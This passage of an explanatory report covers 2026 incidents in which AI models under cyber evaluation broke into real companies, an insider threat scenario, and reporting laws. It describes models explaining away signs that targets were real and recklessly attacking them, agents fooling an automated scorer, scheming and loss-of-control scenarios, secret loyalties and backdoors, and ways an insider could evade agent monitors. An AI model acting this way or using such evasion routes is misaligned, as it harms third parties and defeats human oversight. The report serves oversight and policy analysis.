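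TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* reports instead that someone enabled internet access on purpose to measure the models' attacking skills. That is hard to reconcile with a prompt stating that there was no such access. OpenAI also described its own tests with Irregular as "intended to be isolated from the internet", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Both accounts could still be partly true if Irregular's engineers thought the connection was wanted and the developers thought there was none, which would be the kind of misunderstanding Anthropic described.

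TechRepublic also treats the clash of names as the root cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that the clash was a human error. The staff who designed the test believed that the fictional name belonged to no real entity. This error explains the Opus 4.7 runs and one of OpenAI's tests, but not the cases of Mythos 5 and the internal research model, which reached companies unconnected to the exercise. A sealed network would have protected all the victims, including the one that a better name would have protected.

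Checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet is not difficult. Before the tests begin, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from a machine inside it. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access, live monitoring, and closer reading of transcripts and network logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It says that both companies could have done more of this reading. Each company could easily assume that the other had checked, since both were able to.

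Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is reasonable because the developer decides to run a model without its usual safeguards and justifies this on the grounds that the environment is sealed. It therefore needs its own evidence that the environment is sealed, not just the contractor's word. The check is also more reliable if it is done by someone who did not build the network, which applies the principle of separation of duties to a supplier.

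### Why nobody noticed the open connection

Staff soon notice a network fault that gives a security test too little access, because the test fails. A fault that gives too much access is easier to miss, because the test still runs and produces a result. That result shows only whether the model found the flag, and staff who believe the environment is sealed have no reason to check what else the model accessed.

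Hundreds of uneventful runs seem to staff like good evidence that a set-up with such a fault works, although nobody has tested the connection in any of them. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of opening one of the six. Network logs offered a better chance of finding the fault, since they would show traffic to outside addresses whether or not the model attacked anybody.

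The affected runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic, so there was also time to step in. In all four of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real. As with OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face breach, the evidence was in plain language, but nobody was reading it at the time.

The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. This segregation protected Anthropic but not companies on the open internet, and it may have made the tests seem to need less monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that a test range containing only fictional targets can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. A security department that ranks systems by the value of their data would put such a range near the bottom of its list, even though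 the main danger in it comes from the model.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had detected the activity, whereas Hugging Face had detected its attackers itself. The public software library that hosted Mythos 5's package removed it automatically after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone back to the test.

### What the audits found and missed

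Anthropic carried out its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Staff began reading transcripts on 23 July, found signs of internet access and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July they had identified three incidents. Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims on 27 July, then told the public on 30 July.

Anthropic moved quickly once it had started, and it called the review proactive. That description is partly fair, because no victim had complained. But the April runs had been in the company's records for about three months, and nobody searched them until OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed its breach. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have gone on using the same environments.

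The first search was also incomplete. The AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed other runs with internet access, including the January break-in. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, which had been in talks to review the incidents. A list of test environments, with each one's network access checked, would have helped, just as an inventory would have helped with OpenAI's leftover checkpoint.

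Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review more closely. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This wider search is much stronger evidence than the earlier one because it did not rely on anyone's belief about which environments were sealed.

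The large scan still relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, which is a reason for caution. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on the known incidents, the version that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had kept describing its surroundings as simulated. The large scan caught that case, but it might have missed another in which a model wrote just as confidently about being in a simulation.

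### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own aims or conduct). The models had been told they were offline, and they attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. The company was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped on its own.

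The September report withdrew much of this. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote. It now faulted them for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

Part of the evidence came from restarting models at points in the original runs and changing what they saw. Stronger evidence that the environment was real did little to change Mythos 5's actions until it was unambiguous. The internal research model continued its attack in most of the repeat attempts, so its original decision to stop, which had looked promising, may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, attacking much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

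Newer models have improved, but the problem remains. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far those rates apply outside a simulation. Even if the real rates are much lower, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can't rely on the model to notice a network fault and stop.

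If the incidents had a purely operational cause, sealing the network is enough to prevent more of them, but if the models also tend to explain away signs that they are doing harm, staff need to watch the tests even when they have good reason to think the network is sealed. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and nothing in its later evidence contradicts that. Its first account was preliminary, written within a week of the discovery, and the company corrected it publicly. But for six weeks that account, which placed less of the blame on the models, was the only explanation available, and outsiders had no transcripts with which to dispute it until Anthropic released one.

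METR's investigation could provide a more independent view. By 9 September the two organisations had signed an eight-week agreement, which they can extend. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. These terms are far more generous than those of the outside review of OpenAI's agents. A METR report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November, but it concerned how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation into the incidents.

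### Meta, OpenAI and the contractor's other clients

Anthropic, a client of Irregular, found the fault in its own records and told the firm on 27 July. Meta, another client, learned of its case from Irregular, according to Globes, and confirmed it publicly in the first week of August. The day Meta was told is not public, but ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes Irregular telling the BBC that Meta's problem was the "exact same" one that Anthropic had already disclosed. Meta therefore probably learned of its case because of Anthropic's audit, which another rival's breach had prompted. Meta said it was still investigating and would publish a full report once it had the facts.

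OpenAI disclosed its own Irregular tests, which were separate from the Hugging Face breach, at about the same time. It said that in one test a model had attacked a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name, as in Anthropic's worst case.

Irregular has also worked with Google DeepMind, according to Globes, but no Google test is publicly known to have reached a real company. The cases that Irregular acknowledged in early August involved only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked the company whether any other client had had the same problem. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues", which could mean that there were no other incidents or only that the fault had been fixed. When Irregular later published what it called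 key findings, The Record objected that the post added nothing to the developers' disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents.

Irregular may owe its clients confidentiality, and it would be awkward for a contractor to announce a breach before the client had. But it could have published a total without naming anyone, which would have shown whether the public list was complete. Any further victims have the most to lose from the silence, since the known victims had not detected the intrusions themselves.

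Security specialists disagreed about how alarming the episode was. According to Globes, experts quoted by CNBC thought the coverage somewhat overdramatic, since the models had been told to look for weaknesses and had found one. They also said monitoring could have caught the internet connection in time to stop the tests. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The later cases do not quite establish one either, because Irregular concluded, according to Calcalist, that all the incidents in its environments had the same underlying cause. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what happens when competing developers share a supplier than of how often developers' own tests go wrong.

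Sharing a specialist supplier has some advantages, because the supplier sees more models than any one developer does and can warn every client once it learns of a fault, as Irregular evidently warned Meta. But it can't warn anyone until someone finds the fault. Three of the best-resourced AI companies in the world were using the same contractor's environments, and none of them is known to have discovered before late July that the environments were online.

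## One insider with an unrestricted internal model

No employee of OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have wanted the agents to break into other companies. But an employee who did want to cause harm might have access to the same kind of model, and could give agents the work that once required colleagues. This remains hypothetical. Stix and colleagues mention a "rogue employee" only in a footnote and exclude the case from their report's scope. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* (2026) cites no real example, but describes an insider who gets a model to send its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a foreign government, or who removes its safety filters and directs it to carry out a huge cyberattack.

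### Who has access, and why

Companies publish little about who can use an unreleased model, so Stix and colleagues set out the possibilities. A company may open the model to all its staff, sometimes including contractors. It may restrict access to selected teams, such as the people who built the model and those adding its safeguards. In the most restrictive case, only the chief executive has access.

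Helpful-only models exist mainly for research and testing, and Transformer notes that evaluators often work with them. A refusal would hide what the model can do, which a developer needs to know before release because a determined customer may get around the refusal.

Stix and colleagues point out that frontier companies also give employees access to massive computing clusters so that they can train and run models. At most companies, a job that occupied hundreds of specialised processors for a week would prompt questions, but at an AI developer it may be a routine experiment.

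Access to a helpful-only model and access to large amounts of computing power are each less dangerous alone. A tester with a helpful-only model but little computing power can run only a few agents, while a researcher with a large cluster and the public version of the model will run into refusals. The scenario requires someone with both, and it becomes much worse if that person can also edit the system prompt or switch off logging. The most likely candidates are senior researchers, computing cluster administrators, and executives who can order an exemption for themselves.

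### Agents instead of accomplices

Suppose an employee wants to tamper with the training of the company's next model so that it secretly favours them. Until recently, they would probably have needed someone to prepare the training data, an engineer to run the job and a tester willing to overlook odd results. Even Yahoo's executives needed engineers to write their email scanner. Any of the employee's helpers could have refused, made a careless mistake or reported the plan.

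A project is easier to hide when it involves fewer people. If each accomplice independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that 20 accomplices all keep quiet that year is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With two accomplices, it is about 90%. The 5% is invented, and real accomplices influence one another, but the pattern holds under any similar assumption.

Agents can now do some of the accomplices' work, such as writing code, preparing data, launching experiments and summarising the results. An agent running on a helpful-only model is unlikely to refuse, and it won't alert the security team unless someone has set it up to report misconduct. Human employees sometimes object. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.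 He was objecting to the industry's general course, not to a covert project, but someone with his views would be a risky accomplice.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a broader version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could withhold their cooperation. If AI systems can replace those people, one person or a very small group could seize power without them. Two of the dangers they describe apply directly to an AI developer.

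Exclusive access means that a few people control AI capabilities nobody else has, for example in hacking, persuasion or weapons design. This makes them more capable and leaves everyone else without a comparable system to detect or resist what they are doing. Their advantage shrinks once others have a similar model, so they have a reason to delay releasing theirs.

The other danger is a secret loyalty, where someone trains a model to behave normally in tests but serve one person's interests when the opportunity arises. The company's staff then deploy the model without knowing they are helping that person. Unlike exclusive access, a secret loyalty can survive the model's release. Stix and colleagues add that an employee could subtly alter training data or the measures used to judge a model, creating a hidden flaw that passes from one generation of models to the next.

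Experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which shows that such training can miss a hidden condition. A loyalty to one person would be much harder to build, because the model would have to recognise that person's interests in situations its trainer had not foreseen.

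### Known insider cases

The best-known insider cases at AI developers are simpler. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. The case suggests that one person can disrupt a training run, even without AI agents. Making a model secretly loyal while everything appears to work is much harder, and extra labour would help with that.

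In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. According to his 2024 indictment, he began copying files to a personal account in May 2022. Google detected an upload in December 2023, about a year and a half later. The indictment also alleges that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, to make it look as if he was at work. An AI agent could have helped Ding sort the files, but he would still have needed a person to scan his badge.

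Neither man is known to have directed a team of agents. The closest case to misuse of a model is the February 2025 change to Grok's system prompt, which Stix and colleagues cite as a somewhat related example of what an employee could do with control of a model's instructions. xAI said the employee thought the change would help, so the case is weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

### Apollo's two scenarios

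Stix and colleagues focus on two larger threats from internal deployment. In their loss-of-control scenario, nobody at the company intends harm. The developer gives an AI system the broad task of improving AI research. It does well, so staff trust it with more computing power and larger parts of the work. Ethics reviews, legal checks and attempts to change its goal then get in its way. Each time it gets around one and succeeds, training reinforces the behaviour. Eventually it may conceal what it is doing, which researchers call scheming, and spread through the company's systems until staff can no longer easily remove it.

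Faster research would make this harder to notice. Stix and colleagues assume that training algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year, so that the same performance needs a third of the computing. They suppose that AI assistance raises the yearly gain to ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so a year's progress at the current rate would take six months. They describe the AI system as tripling the rate of progress, but by this arithmetic it only doubles the rate. Tripling it would compress the year into four months. Either way, reviewers would have less time to examine each model before its successor replaced it.

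In the other scenario, undetected accumulation of power, an executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may plan to abuse it from the start, or begin with something harmless and slide into abuse. Corporate wrongdoing usually needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but this group could hand much of the work to the model. Outsiders might not notice either, because software improvements do not require a new data centre that would show up in satellite images or electricity contracts.

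Stix and colleagues, drawing on *AI-Enabled Coups*, extend this scenario to an attack on an elected government. The group might exploit hidden loyalties in military AI, hack automated weapons or secretly develop new ones, and paralyse the official response before anyone could organise resistance. This is the most speculative part of the argument because it depends on models much more capable than today's and on armed forces that rely heavily on AI. Stealing a model or falsifying a safety test would be far easier and is a more realistic aim for one employee.

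That employee's project would combine features of both scenarios, because the employee would direct the agents on purpose but might lose control of them. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents that run without any human's knowledge or permission. This project would differ because the insider would know about the agents and would probably run them from an authorised account.

### Why 300 agents are not 300 employees

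Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. One per cent of that is 300 agents, which is few enough to get lost in daily changes in demand but would be a sizeable department if they were people. This is only an illustration, as there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic has secretly run that many, or that the agents on the platform were helpful-only models.

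But the agents are not equivalent to people, mainly because someone has to direct them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale Anthropic uses to measure automation. At the level called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude has reached this level for 26% of the company's AI research and development. At the level below, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic says none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. An insider who spent five minutes a day checking each of 300 agents would need 25 hours a day.

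Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives a more general limit. If a fraction *s* of a project has to go through one person, and *N* agents working at that person's pace share the rest, the project runs 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast as it would if that person did everything. If a tenth of the work needs the person, 300 agents make the project about 9.7 times as fast, so they are worth roughly ten people. If only a hundredth does, they make it about 75 times as fast. The value of a large group of agents therefore depends heavily on how much they can do unsupervised, which has been rising quickly. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

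The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would then do the work of 100 to 1,000 people. But Anthropic's engineers already find that human code review slows them down, and a lone operator would have nobody to share the reviewing with.

The agents would also tend to make the same mistakes. In a team of 300 people, someone may know that a particular server sends an alert whenever its settings change. If one copy of a model doesn't know this, the other 299 probably don't either. The number of agents is also a poor measure of the available skilled labour, because it includes any that exist for only a few minutes to do one small job.

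The agents have some advantages over employees. They can work all night, and an operator can start another hundred in minutes without recruiting anyone. They can also almost instantly share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. For repetitive work that a program can check, such as testing thousands of small changes to a training recipe, 300 agents might well outperform 300 employees, but they would be much less useful for deciding whom to deceive or when to stop.

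### What stands in the insider's way

Agents' poor judgement is a serious obstacle for a covert project, because one blunder can expose it. OpenAI's agents drew a full response only after they used a shared service so heavily that it failed. An insider would have to watch for such mistakes while doing a normal job. They could choose work that agents already do well, but would still have to trust the agents. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that someone who uses AI to seize power cannot easily use humans to control the AI at the same time. This difficulty makes the project more likely to fail, but a failed project could be more dangerous than a successful one if the agents pursued their own aims.

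Computing records are probably the best protection today. A monitor checks every action that agents take on Anthropic's main platform before it happens. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or a little over 21,000. According to Mint, another system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases go to a person.

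If the 300 agents in the example attracted suspicion at the average rate, the system would flag about 1,000 of their transcripts each week, but a human would see only about one every two weeks. Agents that were stealing a model should look far more suspicious than average, so their transcripts should reach a reviewer sooner. Anthropic says the system is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which is what a patient insider would try to arrange.

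But these figures cover only agents on one platform. A researcher who runs a model directly on a training cluster may not be using that platform, and OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. An insider might also know how the monitor works or be able to change it. Even a good record is useful only if someone who understands it reviews it. In June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious scanning to an approved security test and let the test continue. An insider with a plausible research project might get the same response.

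Ordinary models' refusals are a further barrier. A public version of Claude should refuse to help someone steal its own weights, so safety training can do part of what a reluctant colleague would have done. But this works only if the model can detect the project's purpose. An insider can divide the work into pieces that look harmless, asking one agent to compress a file and another to test a network connection. A helpful-only model removes most of the barrier, which is a good reason to limit such models to named tests and to record every session in a log their users cannot alter.

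Restricting access keeps out potential thieves, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who might object. Stix and colleagues expect little or no meaningful oversight where only a few leaders, bound by confidentiality agreements, can use a model. The problem is worst when the leaders are the insiders, because they can justify keeping their own project secret as a security measure.

A company can avoid part of this trade-off by letting some people inspect how a model is used without letting them use it. A reviewer needs to see who is running agents, how many, and for what purpose, but does not need to be able to start any. *AI-Enabled Coups* goes further and recommends auditing for secret loyalties and giving several independent parties access, so that no small group has exclusive access to the strongest systems.

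Outsiders could also do some of the checking. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators would not depend on the company for their careers and may find it easier to object. But if leadership kept a project from ordinary employees, evaluators with the same access would not see it either.

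## What the law requires developers to report about internal use

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large AI developers to report to the state on the risks of using their own models internally. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act may also apply to a model that its developer uses only internally, but the wording is ambiguous. None of the three state laws requires a developer to list its internal models or tell its own security leadership about them.

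### Which developers and models the state laws cover

AGORA's online archive of AI laws reproduces the text of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any further training the developer adds to an earlier model. A research variant of a frontier model therefore counts too. Most duties concerning internal use apply to large frontier developers, which are those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

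New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it would not cover a model that staff build and run entirely in California.

A threshold based on computing power spares small companies and is fairly easy to apply, but it is a rough guide to danger. A large developer could train a smaller model specifically to find software flaws, use it in-house and leave it out of its reports.

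All three laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An employee who secretly directs 300 agents in a cyberattack does not clearly fit this definition, because a human is supervising the agents. The company would have to treat the agents as evading its own control, which seems a fair reading, though not a certain one.

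### What large developers must report

In all three states, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the public report that accompanies a new model does not cover one that stays in-house. Lending a model to a contractor mainly for testing does not count as deployment either. Developers instead address internal use in their safety frameworks, regular risk summaries and incident reports.

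The framework is a public document in which a large developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer must explain how it handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

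Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads California's version as requiring the company to explain, before extensive internal use, why it believes its safeguards are adequate. The text requires only a description of the company's approach, not a justification for each model. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, so a specific promise in it becomes enforceable.

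Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The word "any" gives the developer considerable freedom. The laws do not specify how often to assess internal use or which models to include, so the developer decides both in the framework it writes.

A critical safety incident, which a developer must report much sooner, is one of the following:

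- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- death or injury resulting from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count).

These conditions are strict. If an employee copied an internal model's weights for a foreign government and nobody was hurt, none of the three laws would require the company to report the theft, however valuable the model was.

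| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Schedule for summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule the agency agrees to |
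| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
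| Protection for staff who report | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a company to count as large. The penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers, so a smaller developer that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

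Unlike the other states, Illinois requires an audit. Law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, reports that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that it was the first with this requirement. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. From 2028, someone outside the company will therefore be able to compare what it does internally with its framework.

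The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local radio report from September, describes the first full-time hire at the new office, DIGIT. By late November, the state had a working registration portal, guidance with quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, and a new AI enforcement unit under the attorney general, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

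It will take time to find out how well these requirements work. The summaries are confidential, and the states will publish only anonymised totals of incidents. California's first such report is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a model that is never sold

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Its main safety duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Developers can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever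 is higher.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models mention only "placing on the market", which means supplying something commercially in the EU for the first time. The rules for AI systems also mention "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use. On a plain reading, the rules for general-purpose models therefore don't cover a model that only its developer uses, though this reading is disputed.

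Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act covers most internally deployed models. Employees rarely use a model on its own. The developer connects it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of an AI system, and puts that system into service when its staff in the EU start using it. Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system in service. Kwon and Casper largely adopt this argument, though Apollo acknowledges that the question is still open.

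The same recital also contains the best argument for the other side. It excludes a company's own model when the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and when nobody's rights are affected. A developer could argue that a research prototype fits this exclusion. That is convincing for a small experiment, but much less so for a model that writes the code of the company's next product, or one that breaks into other people's accounts. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties of their own, so a court might give both parts of the passage less weight than either side would like.

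Even if the Act covers internal use, two exceptions could exclude it. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Apollo considers this exemption narrow, because the Act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at a product. It suggests borrowing the definition from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled, laboratory-scale work that isn't meant to develop a product. Under that definition, the exemption would cover a model built to simulate how a fruit fly walks but not one that speeds up work on the next commercial model. The comparison with chemicals is loose, since "laboratory scale" has no obvious meaning for a computing cluster, and Apollo notes that the European Commission could choose a broader reading.

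Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo says it is not yet clear how much of a model's training the exemption covers. The exemption matters because the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests. A developer could accept everything Apollo says about internal deployment and still argue that a capability evaluation comes before deployment and is therefore exempt.

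The Next Web applied the plain reading to the Hugging Face breach, noting that the duty to report incidents starts once a model is on the market and that OpenAI's main research model was never put on the market. But a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If OpenAI sells Sol in the EU, it could not use this argument for the whole incident.

If the Act does cover an internal model, the AI Office still learns fairly little about it. Kwon and Casper explain that the code of practice requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But the code requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when the developer places the model on the market. For an internal model, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's procedures.

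### An internal research model with twenty users

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million trains a frontier model for research, lets 20 employees use it and never offers it to customers.

In California, the company's published framework must apply to this model, but the company does not have to report on it publicly. The law does not define "extensively", so it is unclear whether use by 20 people could qualify. Kwon and Casper note that the term could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, or to how much the company relies on its output. The number of users is probably the worst test. Few people at OpenAI could use the main model in the Hugging Face breach, but it ran as a very large number of agents.

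The duty to send the state quarterly summaries is not limited to models used "extensively", so if the company assesses catastrophic risk from these employees' use of the model, it has to summarise the result. It could probably do so in a paragraph about its internal models as a group, without naming this one.

New York's requirements are almost the same and apply if any part of the work happens in the state. One researcher using the model from a Manhattan office might be enough. From 2028, Illinois's audit would give an outside auditor a chance to ask about the model, but the auditor would have to know or suspect that it existed.

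The company probably has no obligations under the EU AI Act if neither the researchers nor the results are in the EU. If any researchers or results are in the EU, Apollo interprets the Act as covering the model unless its sole purpose is scientific, though the model would not be covered under a plain reading of "placing on the market".

If a model breaks into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did, but nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, the state laws would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In the Hugging Face case, the agents appear to have been trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. A regulator could argue that the scorer was a form of monitoring, but would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. On the published facts, OpenAI could reasonably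 argue that none of the three laws would have required an incident report.

If the incident did qualify, the developer would have 15 days after discovering it to report it in California. In New York and Illinois, it would have 72 hours from when it learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. An engineer's observation on a Saturday night might start the 72 hours, even if the company's lawyers do not hear about it until Wednesday. A company that wants to meet the deadline has good reason to make staff report such observations quickly.

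### Whether anyone must list the model or tell the security chief

New York and Illinois require large developers to register. The registration form collects company details, such as business names, office addresses, major owners and contacts, but has no space for models. Kwon and Casper write that New York's registration helps regulators identify developers but not the systems they run internally. California does not require registration.

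A developer can't comply without knowing which of its models exceed the threshold, so the laws create some indirect pressure to keep a list. National Law Review advises developers to prepare a memorandum recording how they classified each model and their assumptions about its computing power. This is sensible advice, but the laws don't require it, and a memorandum on the company's main models could easily omit later checkpoints, such as OpenAI's leftover checkpoint.

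New York is the most likely of the three states to require a full list. Its office may adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, so the state might not need new legislation to do so.

The laws specify even less about the role of security leadership. A framework must cover the protection of unreleased model weights and the "internal governance practices" that put the framework into effect. A company would almost certainly need its security staff to write the part on security, but they could help write a general policy and never hear about a particular model. The company can choose whether its framework requires the chief information security officer to approve every internal frontier model. If it does, leaving that person out would be a violation.

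California also requires a large developer to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. At Yahoo, where executives hid an email scanner from the security team, a channel like this could have taken a complaint past the chief executive to the rest of the board. Illinois has similar provisions, according to Morrison Foerster.

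But these special protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes the head of incident response. It may not include a researcher who notices odd behaviour in a training run, although California's general whistleblower law still protects anyone who reports a violation. A security chief also cannot report problems with a model they do not know exists. Illinois's audit comes closest to addressing this, because the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to run them and given them real authority.

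### Gaps in what regulators can find out

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. One is the uncertain scope described above, which comes from the word "extensively" in the American laws and the exceptions in the EU Act.

The laws also treat a model as a fairly fixed product, whereas an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to more tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but nothing will have prompted a new assessment if the company judged each change too small to matter. Quarterly summaries limit the delay but don't remove it. At OpenAI, the 54 days before the decisive alert could all have fallen between two summaries.

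The remaining gap is that regulators may not know an internal model exists. Customers, journalists and competitors examine public models and might alert the authorities to a problem, but nobody outside the company sees an internal model. Regulators may have the power to demand documents, but they have to know what to demand and from whom. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would also ban developers from releasing a model without complying, but the ban would not affect a model that is never released, and the department would not know to ask about a model it had never heard of.

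Governments currently tend to get the details after something has gone wrong. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena can produce far more information than a quarterly summary, but it comes after the harm has happened.

### Proposals for better reporting

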